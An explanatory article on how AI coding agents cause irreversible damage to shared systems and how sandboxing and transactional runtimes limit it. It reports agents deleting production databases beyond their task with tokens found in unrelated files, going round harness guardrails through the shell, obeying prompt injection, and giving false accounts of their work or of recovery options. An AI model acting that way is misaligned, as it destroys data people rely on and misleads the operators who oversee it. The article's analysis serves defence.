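# Irreversible side effects of AI agents on shared state, and how sandboxing reduces them

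## How agents change shared state and why some changes last

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks actions, such as running a command or calling a web service, and ordinary software carries them out. Agents now work on systems that many people depend on, such as customer databases, file stores, cloud settings, and payment accounts. A mistake in one of these systems affects people who never used the agent, and some mistakes persist despite attempts to repair them. Sandboxing means confining an agent to an environment with limited reach, often with a private copy of the real data, so that a person or a rule can check its changes before they affect the shared system.

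### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a company that hosts applications for developers, hosted the database.

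The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day, before anyone had recovered any data, and most of the press coverage relies on that post. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning a login or key that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it then removed a Railway volume, the disk-like unit of storage that holds a database's files.

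To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action in the account, including deletion. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. There was no confirmation step, and the production database was deleted in nine seconds, by Crane's count.

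The deletion also removed the backups. Railway lists as a caveat of its backup feature that wiping a volume deletes all backups, and its Postgres guide includes the sentence "Backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself." The newest copy PocketOS could still access was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails, while renters arrived to collect cars and the staff had no record of who they were. Customers who had signed up within the last 90 days were missing from the restored database, but they still had Stripe accounts and Stripe continued to bill them.

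Railway recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery came within 30 minutes of their getting in touch. Those 30 minutes can't be counted from Crane's first alert, because Crane says he notified Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

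Several accounts misreport how the incident ended. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats three months of records as permanently lost. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". However, the AI Incident Database, a separate public register, mentions that Railway helped recover the data.

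Crane is the only source for what led to the request, including the staging task, the mismatch and the purpose of the token. A second source covers the request itself. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The deletion ran immediately and could not be undone, although the same action in Railway's web dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

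Crane and Abdelwahab seem to disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but Crane was also complaining about which actions it allows. Even within one project, it is strange that a token for managing domains can delete a database.

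Abdelwahab is less clear about the backups. He writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. He doesn't say which of these the restored data came from. The difference hardly mattered to PocketOS, which could reach neither on that Saturday.

Press coverage emphasized the agent's "confession", a text it produced when Crane asked for an explanation. In it, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including a ban on running destructive commands unless asked, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The text is fairly good evidence of which rules were in the agent's instructions, because Crane could compare it with his own project rules and Cursor's documented ones. It is much weaker evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generates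 such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, not from a record of what caused its actions.

### The agent loop, and the terms for what it does

The deletion resulted from a cycle that all such agents share, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes for coding agents. The language model only produces text. A program called the harness, such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code, sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the call, perhaps after asking the user for approval, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

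Some tools are narrow, such as one that reads a file, but the shell tool runs any command that the user could type. An agent can use it to start other programs or contact any service on the network. The command that Crane printed is a one-line shell command that sends a web request.

The model sees the result of a call only after the harness has executed it. If the result reveals a mistake, it has already happened, and whether anyone can undo it depends on arrangements made before the call. In PocketOS's case, those arrangements were a backup inside the volume and an old copy outside it.

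The production database was *shared state*, meaning data, settings or services that other people or programs also read or change. The operator is whoever runs the agent and is responsible for it. A *mutation* is a write, deletion or settings change to state that the operator controls and could in principle restore. An *external effect* is an action that people or systems outside the operator's control can see or act on, such as an email, a payment or a call to another company's service. The PocketOS deletion had features of both. The data belonged to PocketOS, but the deletion was a request to Railway, which controlled the copies that could reverse it.

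Suppose a company tells an agent to remove inactive accounts. The agent deletes 1,200 rows from a shared database, edits a retention setting (which controls how long the system keeps old data), cancels subscriptions at a payment provider and emails the account holders. The deleted rows and the changed setting are mutations, and a good backup can restore both. The cancellations and emails are external effects, and restoring the company's backup doesn't remove the emails from the recipients' inboxes.

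An *irreversible action* is one after which the operator cannot restore what mattered about the earlier state with the means, time and permissions available. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. On Saturday morning PocketOS had no means of getting its bookings back, so the deletion was irreversible for PocketOS. Railway had restored the data by Monday, but that was too late to help with Saturday's car handovers, which were part of what mattered.

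The remaining terms describe ways of keeping out of this position:

- A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials an agent can reach. Crane's staging environment was not one in this sense, because the agent could read the file with the token and could contact Railway's servers.
- A *snapshot* is a saved state to which the operator can return a system. Railway's volume backups were snapshots, with the defect that they died together with the thing they copied.
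- A *commit* is the step that makes private changes permanent and releases any effects held back until then. Railway's dashboard put something like this step 48 hours after a request to delete. In the API, request and commit were the same moment.
- A *rollback* discards changes and returns to an earlier saved state. Crane's first repair was a rollback of three months, and it cost him every booking made in between.
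- *Compensation* is a new action meant to offset one that has already taken effect. If PocketOS had refunded the customers whom Stripe billed while their accounts were missing, that would have been compensation: the money goes back, but the charge still happened.

"Undo" can mean either rollback or compensation, so the two are easy to confuse. Rollback needs a saved state and works only on what that state covers, while compensation needs the cooperation of whoever received the effect and leaves a trace. The mismatch with Stripe arose because one system was rolled back while another, outside PocketOS's control, continued from its current state.

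### What 290 public reports contain

The PocketOS deletion is one famous case. For a paper at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The paper also presents their own filesystem, YoloFS, as a remedy. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, ending just before the PocketOS deletion. Of these, 205 came from issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, OpenAI's Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, and ten other harnesses for the rest. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

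The 290 reports consist of 158 incidents, which caused confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws without demonstrated impact. Some of the reports are minor, such as a request for clearer warning labels on dangerous commands and a complaint that one product kept asking for permission after the user had turned those prompts off.

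The researchers first read 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions. An agent then labelled all 290, which provided a cross-check on the first 100, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions as they went. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so differences of a few percentage points between categories are not very reliable.

The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits. Overwriting was the most common kind, at 44%, such as replacing source files with stubs or cutting files to zero length. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets, such as passwords and keys, made up 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have a legitimate reason to work outside the project, since programs keep their settings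 and shared packages there. Restricting an agent to its project folder would therefore block a good deal of ordinary work.

Among the reports that indicate whether the user could recover, the harm was unrecoverable in 40%, with a total loss in 23% and a partial loss in 17%. It was easy to repair in another 31%, usually with a version-control command, and took substantial effort to repair in 29%. The 40% does not apply to all 207 reports, or to all the damage that agents do. It also reflects what was known when each report was written, and outcomes can change afterwards. A researcher who labelled the PocketOS case from Crane's post would have recorded a partial, unrecoverable loss, and that label would have been wrong within two days.

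Unlike the other changes, a leak can't be reversed with a snapshot. Restoring a file undoes a deletion, but once an attacker has a password, the owner can only replace it and hope to do so before the attacker uses it.

In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, as in Crane's case, and in 11% it made false statements, such as invented test results or recovery steps. An operator who relies on the agent's summary will therefore miss the damage in most of these cases.

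### Causes

Zhong and colleagues traced the causes in all 290 reports to the model, the harness or the user. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of approval requests in 105. A report can have more than one of these causes, and the average is about 1.7. The narrower categories also overlap.

| Role | Cause | Reports | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | The agent deletes files that the user wanted archived |
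| Model | Unfollowed instructions | 56 | The agent acknowledges a rule and then breaks it |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | The agent obeys an attacker's text hidden in a web page or file |
| Harness | Guardrail failure | 147 | A shell command gets around a rule that covers only the built-in tools |
| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | Fixed rules permit too much, or block so much that users switch them off |
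| User | Automatic approval | 80 | The user lets every action run without a prompt |
| User | Uninformative approval | 31 | The prompt displays a command but not its effect on files |

Half of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions involve a mechanical fault. When a session grows long, the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and the user's rule can be lost. The model then fails to follow the rule because the text it receives no longer includes it, so a more capable model would not fix the problem.

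Most of the guardrail failures are also of one type. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own tools, for instance by forbidding them to read a certain file, but the agent got around the restriction through the shell. In 52, a filter judged commands by their wording, so it might block `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but allow a line of Python that deletes the same files. Sandboxes appear in 41 reports, either because they blocked legitimate builds and tests or because the agent damaged files inside the boundary, where it had permission to write.

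The PocketOS incident fits several rows of this table. The agent took an action nobody wanted, against written instructions from both Cursor and Crane, and nothing in its environment restricted the command or the token it used. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and Zhong and colleagues conclude the same from the 56 reports.

The table may overstate how often the harness is at fault compared with the model. Seven in ten of the reports come from GitHub issues, which people open to get a product fixed. Someone whose agent merely misunderstood a request has less reason to file one. The 83 weaknesses probably skew the count the same way, since a flaw that hasn't harmed anyone is usually a flaw in a guardrail. The table is good evidence that all of these failures occur and that they combine, but it doesn't establish which of them causes the most harm.

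### Why the reports give no rate of harm

An operator can't use these numbers to estimate how likely a given task is to go wrong. Let N be the number of tasks that people gave to agents over the two years, p the share that ended in harm, and q the share of harmful tasks that someone described in public and the researchers then found. The 158 incidents equal N × p × q, and the reports determine only that product. Suppose, for illustration, that N is 100 million. Then p is about 1 in 6,300 if the collection includes one in a hundred harmful tasks, and about 1 in 63 if it includes one in ten thousand. An operator would act very differently on these two rates, but both are consistent with the 158 incidents.

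People are more likely to report some kinds of harm than others, which distorts the percentages as well as the total. Someone who loses a home directory is likely to report it, but people who restore a file in ten seconds mostly don't, so the 40% unrecoverable is probably too high as a share of all harm. Unnoticed harm biases the figure in the other direction, because users can't report damage they never discover. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known. The 8% in which the victim stayed unaware came from security researchers, mostly about stolen credentials. Claude Code had 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot had 28, but these counts don't show which product is safer, since the two may differ in how many people use them and where those people complain.

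The study also covers only harm through files on the user's own machine. It excludes cases where an agent emails the wrong customers, or deletes a volume through a cloud provider's API, as Cursor did at PocketOS. To calculate how often agents cause harm, someone would have to count all tasks, including the many that caused none, and the companies that run the harnesses are best placed to do that.

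## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Nobody can yet predict how often an agent will make a harmful mistake, but an operator can work out beforehand which mistakes could be repaired. Database engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed, because a bank's computer can crash halfway through a transfer. Most current schemes for agents are derived from the ones those engineers developed.

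### Gray's three kinds of action

Jim Gray worked on databases at the computer maker Tandem. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace, such as the debit and the credit that make up a transfer. He divides the actions inside a transaction into three kinds:

- An *unprotected* action needs no undoing, such as a write to a temporary file.
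- A *protected* action is one that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails. Ordinary database writes belong here.
- A *real* action is one that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps.

The system can undo a protected action because it logs the old and new value of everything it changes. If the transaction fails, it works back through the log and restores the old values. Gray points out that the log cannot reverse a real action, so the system first records the intention and carries out the action only after the transaction commits.

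Gray also counts the commit as a real action, so a database write is protected only while its transaction is open. After that, the only remedy in his model is a compensating transaction, such as a second payment to someone the company underpaid. An agent's deletion can therefore be fully reversible until the transaction commits and final afterwards.

Gray then shows where this scheme breaks down. A travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel for one customer, who thinks of the trip as a single transaction. The airline treats the flight booking as a complete transaction, so the travel agent can cancel it but can't abort it, and the airline can see the booking before anyone has decided whether the trip will go ahead. He proposes that each such booking record, when it runs, the compensating transaction that would cancel it. If all else fails, that transaction can send a person a request for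 help. An AI agent that calls other companies' services is in the same position as the travel agent.

### Effect classes for agents

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, start from nearly the same holiday booking, with a confirmation email added at the end. Atomix is a runtime, meaning software that sits between an agent and its tools and carries out the calls. It sorts effects by whether compensation can undo them and by whether the runtime can delay them, which gives four classes:

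- *Reversible* effects, such as file edits and database writes, run at once. If the task fails, the runtime runs their compensations in reverse order. Refundable purchases count as reversible with a cost.
- *Bufferable* effects, such as changes to local files or to memory, wait in a private holding area. The runtime applies them at commit or throws them away.
- *Irreversible and gated* effects, such as emails, money transfers and physical actions, don't run until commit. Until then the agent receives only a notice that its call is in a queue.
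- *Idempotent effects with a known outcome* include payment services that accept an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. They run at once like reversible effects, but the developer doesn't have to write a compensation for them.

"Reversible" in Atomix is a looser term than Gray's "protected", because outsiders can see a reversible effect while the task is running, and compensation comes afterwards. The hotel in the booking example receives a reservation and then a cancellation, and it may keep a fee. File changes appear under two headings because their class depends on how a developer has connected the tool to Atomix. A developer who labels a tool wrongly removes the protection. In one test, a wrong label released 300 of 500 messages that the runtime should have stopped.

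The idempotent class mostly concerns whether an action is safe to retry, rather than whether it can be undone. An idempotency key stops a retry from charging a customer twice, but it doesn't refund the first payment. The term's meaning also varies. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which also classifies agent actions, uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing in the outside world, such as reading a file. An operator who sees the label on a tool should check which meaning applies.

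Metere (2026) gives a stricter test in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, where skills are the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. An effect is reversible only if the runtime has a recent snapshot of the object and can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. A refundable purchase fails this test because the merchant has to agree to the refund. Deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime doesn't control also fails, even if the store's owner has a copy.

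An operator can apply this test without relying on anyone's promises, but it puts a ten-dollar refundable charge in the same class as a wire transfer. Metere's default is to ask a human about every irreversible call, though he expects busy people to approve such requests without reading them. The test works well for deciding which actions may run without a check. For actions that fail it, the operator still needs to know whether compensation is available, a distinction that Atomix and *Revisable by Design* keep.

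A compensable action can still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns. The paper, which sorts agent actions into five reversibility classes, treats severity separately from reversibility, and operators should too. For example, an accidental $50,000 charge can be refunded, but the customer's rent payment may bounce in the meantime.

### Relative reachability

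A class also doesn't show how much an irreversible action destroys. Dropping a table of ten test entries and dropping the customer table fall in the same class if neither has a backup. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) made an early attempt to quantify the loss in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They worked with reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They wanted to subtract a penalty for side effects from that reward, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything the agent must not break.

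The penalty depends on which states of the world remain within reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the world is already in y, 0 if there is no way to get there, and γ^N if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is a number slightly below 1. (Where the outcome is uncertain, R is the expected value under the best available plan.) Let b be the baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and a the actual state. The relative reachability penalty is

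d(a; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(a; s), 0)

where S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state s in the set. For each state, the formula takes the loss in reachability compared with the baseline. The max sets any gain to zero, so that a new possibility can't cancel out a lost one.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account record together with the files the customer had uploaded, and consider only three states:

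1. Both the record and the files are gone.
2. The record exists but the files are gone.
3. Both exist.

If the agent had done nothing, the operator could still reach any of these three states almost at once, so the baseline values are (1, 1, 1), ignoring the tiny discount for a step or two. After the deletion, with no backup, the operator can reach only the state with nothing left, so the actual values are (1, 0, 0). The losses are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3.

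Now suppose a backup exists that includes the records but not the files, and that restoring it takes many steps. The actual values become (1, 0.5, 0), the losses are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the penalty falls to 1/2. With γ at 0.99, a value that Krakovna and colleagues used, the 0.5 corresponds to about 69 steps to restore the records.

A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent can return to the baseline itself. In this example, the files are gone with or without the backup, so the penalty would be 1 either way and the agent would have no reason to prefer the deletion with a backup. Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference between the two penalties in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way and couldn't restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushed. The agent with the simpler penalty took the shortest path and got the box permanently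 stuck in a corner, while the agent with relative reachability took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved.

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's behaviour. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. When the researchers computed relative reachability against the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. The agent no longer had that incentive when they used what would have happened without it as the baseline.

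An operator can make the same mistake when repairing a database. Restoring last night's snapshot over a live system brings back the starting state but also erases everything other people have entered since. The operator wants the state the database would be in if the agent had never touched it, and usually no snapshot contains exactly that.

Live services have far too many states for the exact formula, which needs the reachability between every pair of them. A table of 1,200 rows, each either present or deleted, already has 2^1200 states, roughly a 1 followed by 361 zeros. The method also needs a simulator to work out what would have happened without the agent, and no company has a simulator of its payment provider or its customers. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest using a set of representative states instead. They also point out that the formula gives every state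 equal weight, although people care about some far more than others, and that it measures the way back in steps rather than money. A one-step restore would therefore count as easy even if it were very expensive.

### Five questions to ask before an action

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, gives the definition used in automated planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This is too broad for an operator, who must also be able to carry out that sequence. After the PocketOS deletion, such a sequence existed, but only Railway could carry it out. Five questions help determine whether an operator can reverse an action themselves.

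1. *Who controls the object?* If the operator does, a rollback may be possible. If another company does, the operator can only ask that company for one.

2. *Is there an independent copy?* A copy is independent if neither the action nor the agent's credentials can destroy it. It also has to contain what matters and be recent enough to be useful, and someone should have tried restoring from it.

3. *How long is the undo window?* There are two deadlines here. The operator must notice the mistake before the option to reverse it expires, and must finish the repair before the loss does its damage. If a provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours and the company reviews the agent's work every Monday, a deletion on Tuesday is irreversible in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes the window into account when it rates a trade within its cancellation period as partially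 reversible and a wire transfer as irreversible.

4. *What does undoing cost?* The cost includes fees and staff time, and also other people's work. Gray describes the case where one transaction changes a record, another changes it again, and the first then needs undoing. Putting back the original value would destroy the second change as well. If both changes are additions to a balance, the system can subtract the first amount and leave the second alone, but most edits don't separate so neatly.

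5. *Who has already seen the change or acted on it?* Databases hide unfinished changes from other transactions for this reason. If a second transaction reads a change and commits, undoing the first would require undoing the second, and it is too late for that. People are harder to deal with, since, as Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out, nobody can unread an email.

An action is recoverable if the operator can restore the earlier state without outside help, in time and at a tolerable cost, before anyone has acted on the change in a significant way. If the operator can't do this, but a refund, cancellation or correction would offset most of the harm, the action is compensable. Otherwise it is irreversible. An operator who doesn't know whether a condition is met should assume it isn't, because they can't plan on using, for example, a backup that may not exist.

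### The account-removal task

The hypothetical account-removal task from the previous section has four actions to classify: the row deletion, the retention edit, the cancellations and the emails. Suppose the company backs up its database at 2 a.m. to a store the agent can't reach, and the agent runs at 3 p.m.

The company can recover the deleted rows if it works carefully. Restoring the whole database would erase 13 hours of everyone's work. A better repair is to load the backup elsewhere and copy back only the 1,200 missing rows and any linked records the database deleted with them. That still loses any changes to those accounts since 2 a.m. Inactive accounts wouldn't have any, but the company will want the rows back mainly if the agent chose the wrong accounts, and some of those may have been in use that morning.

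Changing the retention setting can destroy data, even though it looks like the most harmless of the four actions. Suppose the agent shortens retention from 90 days to 30. Someone can change it back in seconds, but if a cleanup job runs at midnight, it will delete every record between 30 and 90 days old. After that, those records can only be restored from a backup. If the same setting also controls how long the company keeps its backups, the change can make the row deletion permanent too. Someone who discovers after six weeks that the wrong rows were deleted will find that the backup they need is gone. The operator has to classify the actions together, because each one looks recoverable when considered separately.

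The subscriptions are stored in the payment provider's system, so the company's own backup doesn't cover them. If the provider lets customers stay subscribed until the end of the billing period, the company may be able to withdraw the cancellations before then. Cancellations that take effect immediately are compensable at best, because the company has to set up new subscriptions and perhaps ask customers to enter their card details again, which some of them won't do.

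The emails are irreversible once they leave the company's mail system. An apology is a form of compensation, but it arrives after a customer has read that the account is closed and perhaps signed up with a competitor. The emails also make the other repairs less complete, because even if the company restores all 1,200 rows, the customers still believe their accounts are closed.

### One command in several classes

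The table applies the same questions to some common actions. DNS is the system that translates a website's name into a network address. The classes assume an ordinary setup and would change with a different one. For example, some key-management services wait several days before deleting a key, and the deletion can be undone until then.

| Action | Way back | What stays changed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
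| `DELETE` in a transaction that hasn't committed | The database rolls it back | Nothing | Recoverable |
| Dropped table, with an independent backup | The operator restores the table | Entries newer than the backup | Recoverable at a cost |
| Dropped table, with no independent backup | None | The whole table | Irreversible |
| Deleted encryption key, with no other copy | None, though the encrypted data is still there | Everything encrypted with that key, including backups | Irreversible |
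| DNS change | The operator restores the old record | Some visitors reach the wrong address until stored answers expire, and email may go astray | Recoverable after a delay, except for lost email |
| Refundable charge | The merchant refunds it | Fees, and anything the customer couldn't pay meanwhile | Compensable |
| Email | None after delivery | What the recipient knows | Irreversible |
| Leaked secret, such as a password | None, though the owner can replace it | Whatever someone did or copied before the replacement | Irreversible |

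The two dropped tables differ only in whether a copy exists elsewhere, and you can't tell that from the command. Whether the `DELETE` statement in the account-removal task can be undone also depends on its surroundings. In an open transaction, `ROLLBACK` undoes it. If the database commits each statement automatically, the company needs its backup, and if the agent later deletes the volume that holds the backup, there is nothing left to restore. If another program watches the table and sends a farewell message whenever a row is deleted, restoring the backup won't recall the message.

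Metere defines a file write as reversible if it passes through the runtime's buffer, which can discard it, and irreversible if it bypasses the buffer. Likewise, the PocketOS deletion would have been recoverable if the request had gone through Railway's dashboard instead of its API.

An earlier failure in the same session can also make a reversible action irreversible. Moving a file is normally among the easiest actions to undo, but Vanlightly recounts a case in which it destroyed a user's files. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to create a folder, carried on as though it had succeeded, and then moved the files one by one into the nonexistent folder.

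Labels attached to a tool can't capture whether its actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer declare whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. None of these labels corresponds to reversibility. Sending an email only adds a message but can't be undone, and a deletion counts as destructive even though it may be easy to repair. An unlabelled tool is treated as destructive by default. Under the standard, client software should not trust the labels unless it trusts the server that supplies them.

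Lists of action types have the same problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rates infrastructure changes, such as deploying software to production, as irreversible, although a company that keeps the previous version ready can often switch back in minutes. *Revisable by Design* goes further and assigns each task a reversibility ratio that is fixed by its tools and known before the task begins. That is plausible only if "its tools" includes the backups, permissions and undo windows, and if these all stay the same during the run, unlike the retention setting.

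The agent isn't a reliable judge of whether an action can be undone either. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, it told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Someone who has checked the backups and the provider's terms should therefore classify the action, and the classification should apply to a particular call in a particular setting.

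Some calls will remain unclassified. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), another runtime for agents, rejects a tool call that lacks a description of its resources or effects, or records it as having gone beyond what the runtime can restore. Treating unknown calls as irreversible will sometimes delay the use of a harmless tool until someone documents it, but that delay is minor compared with learning a call's correct class only after it has run.

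## Running actions on a private copy before making them permanent

When an operator can't tell whether an action is reversible, the action can first run on a private copy of the data, where a mistake does little harm. *Speculative execution* means running an action before anyone has decided to keep its changes, which stay private until then. Processors have long done this by starting on instructions that a program may not need and discarding the results if it doesn't.

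For an agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. *Snapshot.* The runtime notes the current version of the shared data and makes a private copy. Copy-on-write storage keeps this cheap, because it duplicates only the parts that later change.
2. *Run.* The action works on the copy. Anything that would leave the copy, such as an email, waits in a queue.
3. *Record.* The runtime lists what the action read, with version numbers, and what it wrote.
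4. *Check.* Before the commit, the runtime compares the versions on the list with the shared data. If one has changed, the action relied on something that may no longer be true.
5. *Commit or discard.* If the check passes and the approver accepts the changes, the runtime writes them to the shared data and releases the queue. Otherwise it deletes both, and the agent can start again from a fresh copy.

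The check for changes made since the copy was taken is easy to leave out. Suppose that in the account-removal task the agent gets its copy at 3 p.m., finds 1,200 accounts that nobody has used for a year, and deletes them from the copy. A manager approves the deletion at 4 p.m., but six of those customers have logged in since 3 p.m. If the company keeps login records in a separate table, those logins don't change the account rows, so a runtime that compares only the rows it is about to delete will find no conflict. It has to compare the login records too, because the agent relied on them. It must also check and write in a single step, or another customer could log in after the check but before the deletion.

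A runtime has more trouble identifying which data an action depends on when a language model chooses the action than when an ordinary program does. Anything in the conversation can influence the model's next action, and the runtime can't tell which results the model used. The cautious choice is to treat everything the agent has read since the snapshot as a dependency, but on a busy system that will force many needless restarts.

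### Safety and speed

In the account-removal task, the agent has already chosen its action and the operator doesn't know whether it is safe. Running the action on a private copy first delays the removal, but before anything becomes permanent, it lets the approver see the result, such as how many of the 1,200 accounts still had a paid subscription.

Most research on speculative agents aims to remove delays rather than prevent irreversible side effects. A fast program predicts the agent's next action, and the runtime starts that action while the agent is still deciding. If the agent chooses the same action, the result is ready. The runtime can also try several plans at once, each on its own copy, and keep one, though a runtime such as Atomix then has to clean up after the plans it discards.

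If an agent is about to delete the wrong table and the fast program predicts this, the runtime commits the deletion because the prediction was correct. Papers in this field often call their methods "lossless", meaning that the outcome is the same as without speculation, including any mistakes. An operator who adopts such a system for its private copies still needs an approver.

### The output commit problem

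Nobody outside the private copy should see a change that the runtime may still undo. Engineers working on crash recovery faced this problem decades ago. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy et al., 2002) describes groups of programs that periodically save their state and, after a crash, restart from a saved state, or checkpoint. If a program returns to a checkpoint from before it sent a message, the recipient has a message that the sender has no record of sending. The recipient must then roll back too, and so may any programs it has sent messages to since. In the worst case, called the domino effect, every program goes back to the beginning.

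Printing and paying out cash are real actions in Gray's sense, so they can't be tried on a private copy first. Elnozahy and colleagues call devices such as printers and cash machines the outside world. Before sending output to these devices, the system must ensure that no later failure can erase the state that produced it. This is the *output commit problem*, and solving it always delays the output.

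The simplest solution is to save every incoming message to disk before acting on it, which slows everything down. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent from the 1980s, describes a faster method. Programs act on messages and exchange results immediately, and the system holds back only output that would leave it. The system uses dependency vectors to determine when it can release that output. Each program keeps a dependency vector, a list that records, for every program, the latest message processed there on which the list keeper's current state depends. Each program attaches its list to every message it sends.

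Suppose the first of three programs has the list (5, 2, 0) and processes its sixth message, which arrives with the list (3, 4, 1). Its own entry becomes 6, and it keeps the larger number for each of the others, so the new list is (6, 4, 1). If the program then has something to print, the printer has to wait until the three programs have saved their messages up to the sixth, fourth and first respectively. After that, no crash can undo what led to the printout.

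Agents need the same rule, but a crash is only one reason to discard their work. The approver may reject it, or the check may show that the data has changed. In the account-removal task, the company could still discard the list of inactive accounts at 4 p.m., so the farewell emails based on that list must wait until the commit. The wait is also longer, since saving a message to disk takes milliseconds and a manager may take an hour to approve the work.

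The patent's method of replaying saved messages after a crash also assumes that a program in the same state will respond to the same message in the same way, but a language model often won't. A runtime should therefore save the model's answers and reuse them when it restarts a crashed agent, rather than query the model again. Otherwise the agent could produce a different list of accounts after the emails to the first list have gone out.

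### Speculator

Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, built these ideas into the Linux operating system as Speculator, which speeds up access to files stored on a server. A computer keeps local copies of such files, but before a program can use one, the computer has to check with the server that the copy is current, and the program waits for the reply. The copy is nearly always current, so Speculator takes a checkpoint of the program and lets it continue without waiting. If the copy turns out to be out of date, Speculator restores the checkpoint and runs the program again from there. A checkpoint of a small program took 52 microseconds, while a message took 229 microseconds to reach the server and return.

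While a program runs on a guess, none of its effects may reach the user or an external device. Nightingale and colleagues first made such a program wait whenever it made a request to the operating system, which is slow but always correct. They then let through requests that change nothing, followed by those that change only the program's own state, and then changes to file systems that can undo them. Their system, Speculator, holds output for the screen or the network in memory until the guess proves right, and discards it if the guess is wrong. A request to reboot the machine still has to wait. It makes sense to let through an agent's tool calls in the same order, starting with those that change nothing.

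Speculator lets other programs on the same machine see unconfirmed changes only if it can roll those programs back too. Suppose program A is running on one guess and program B on another. A writes to a temporary file, so Speculator marks the file as dependent on A's guess. Before B writes to the same file, Speculator takes a new checkpoint of B and marks B as dependent on A's guess as well. If that guess fails, Speculator removes both writes from the file, returns A to its checkpoint, and returns B to its new checkpoint. Without a record of the dependency, B would continue with a result based on a write that had been undone. Agents that share a folder can come to depend on one another's changes in the same way.

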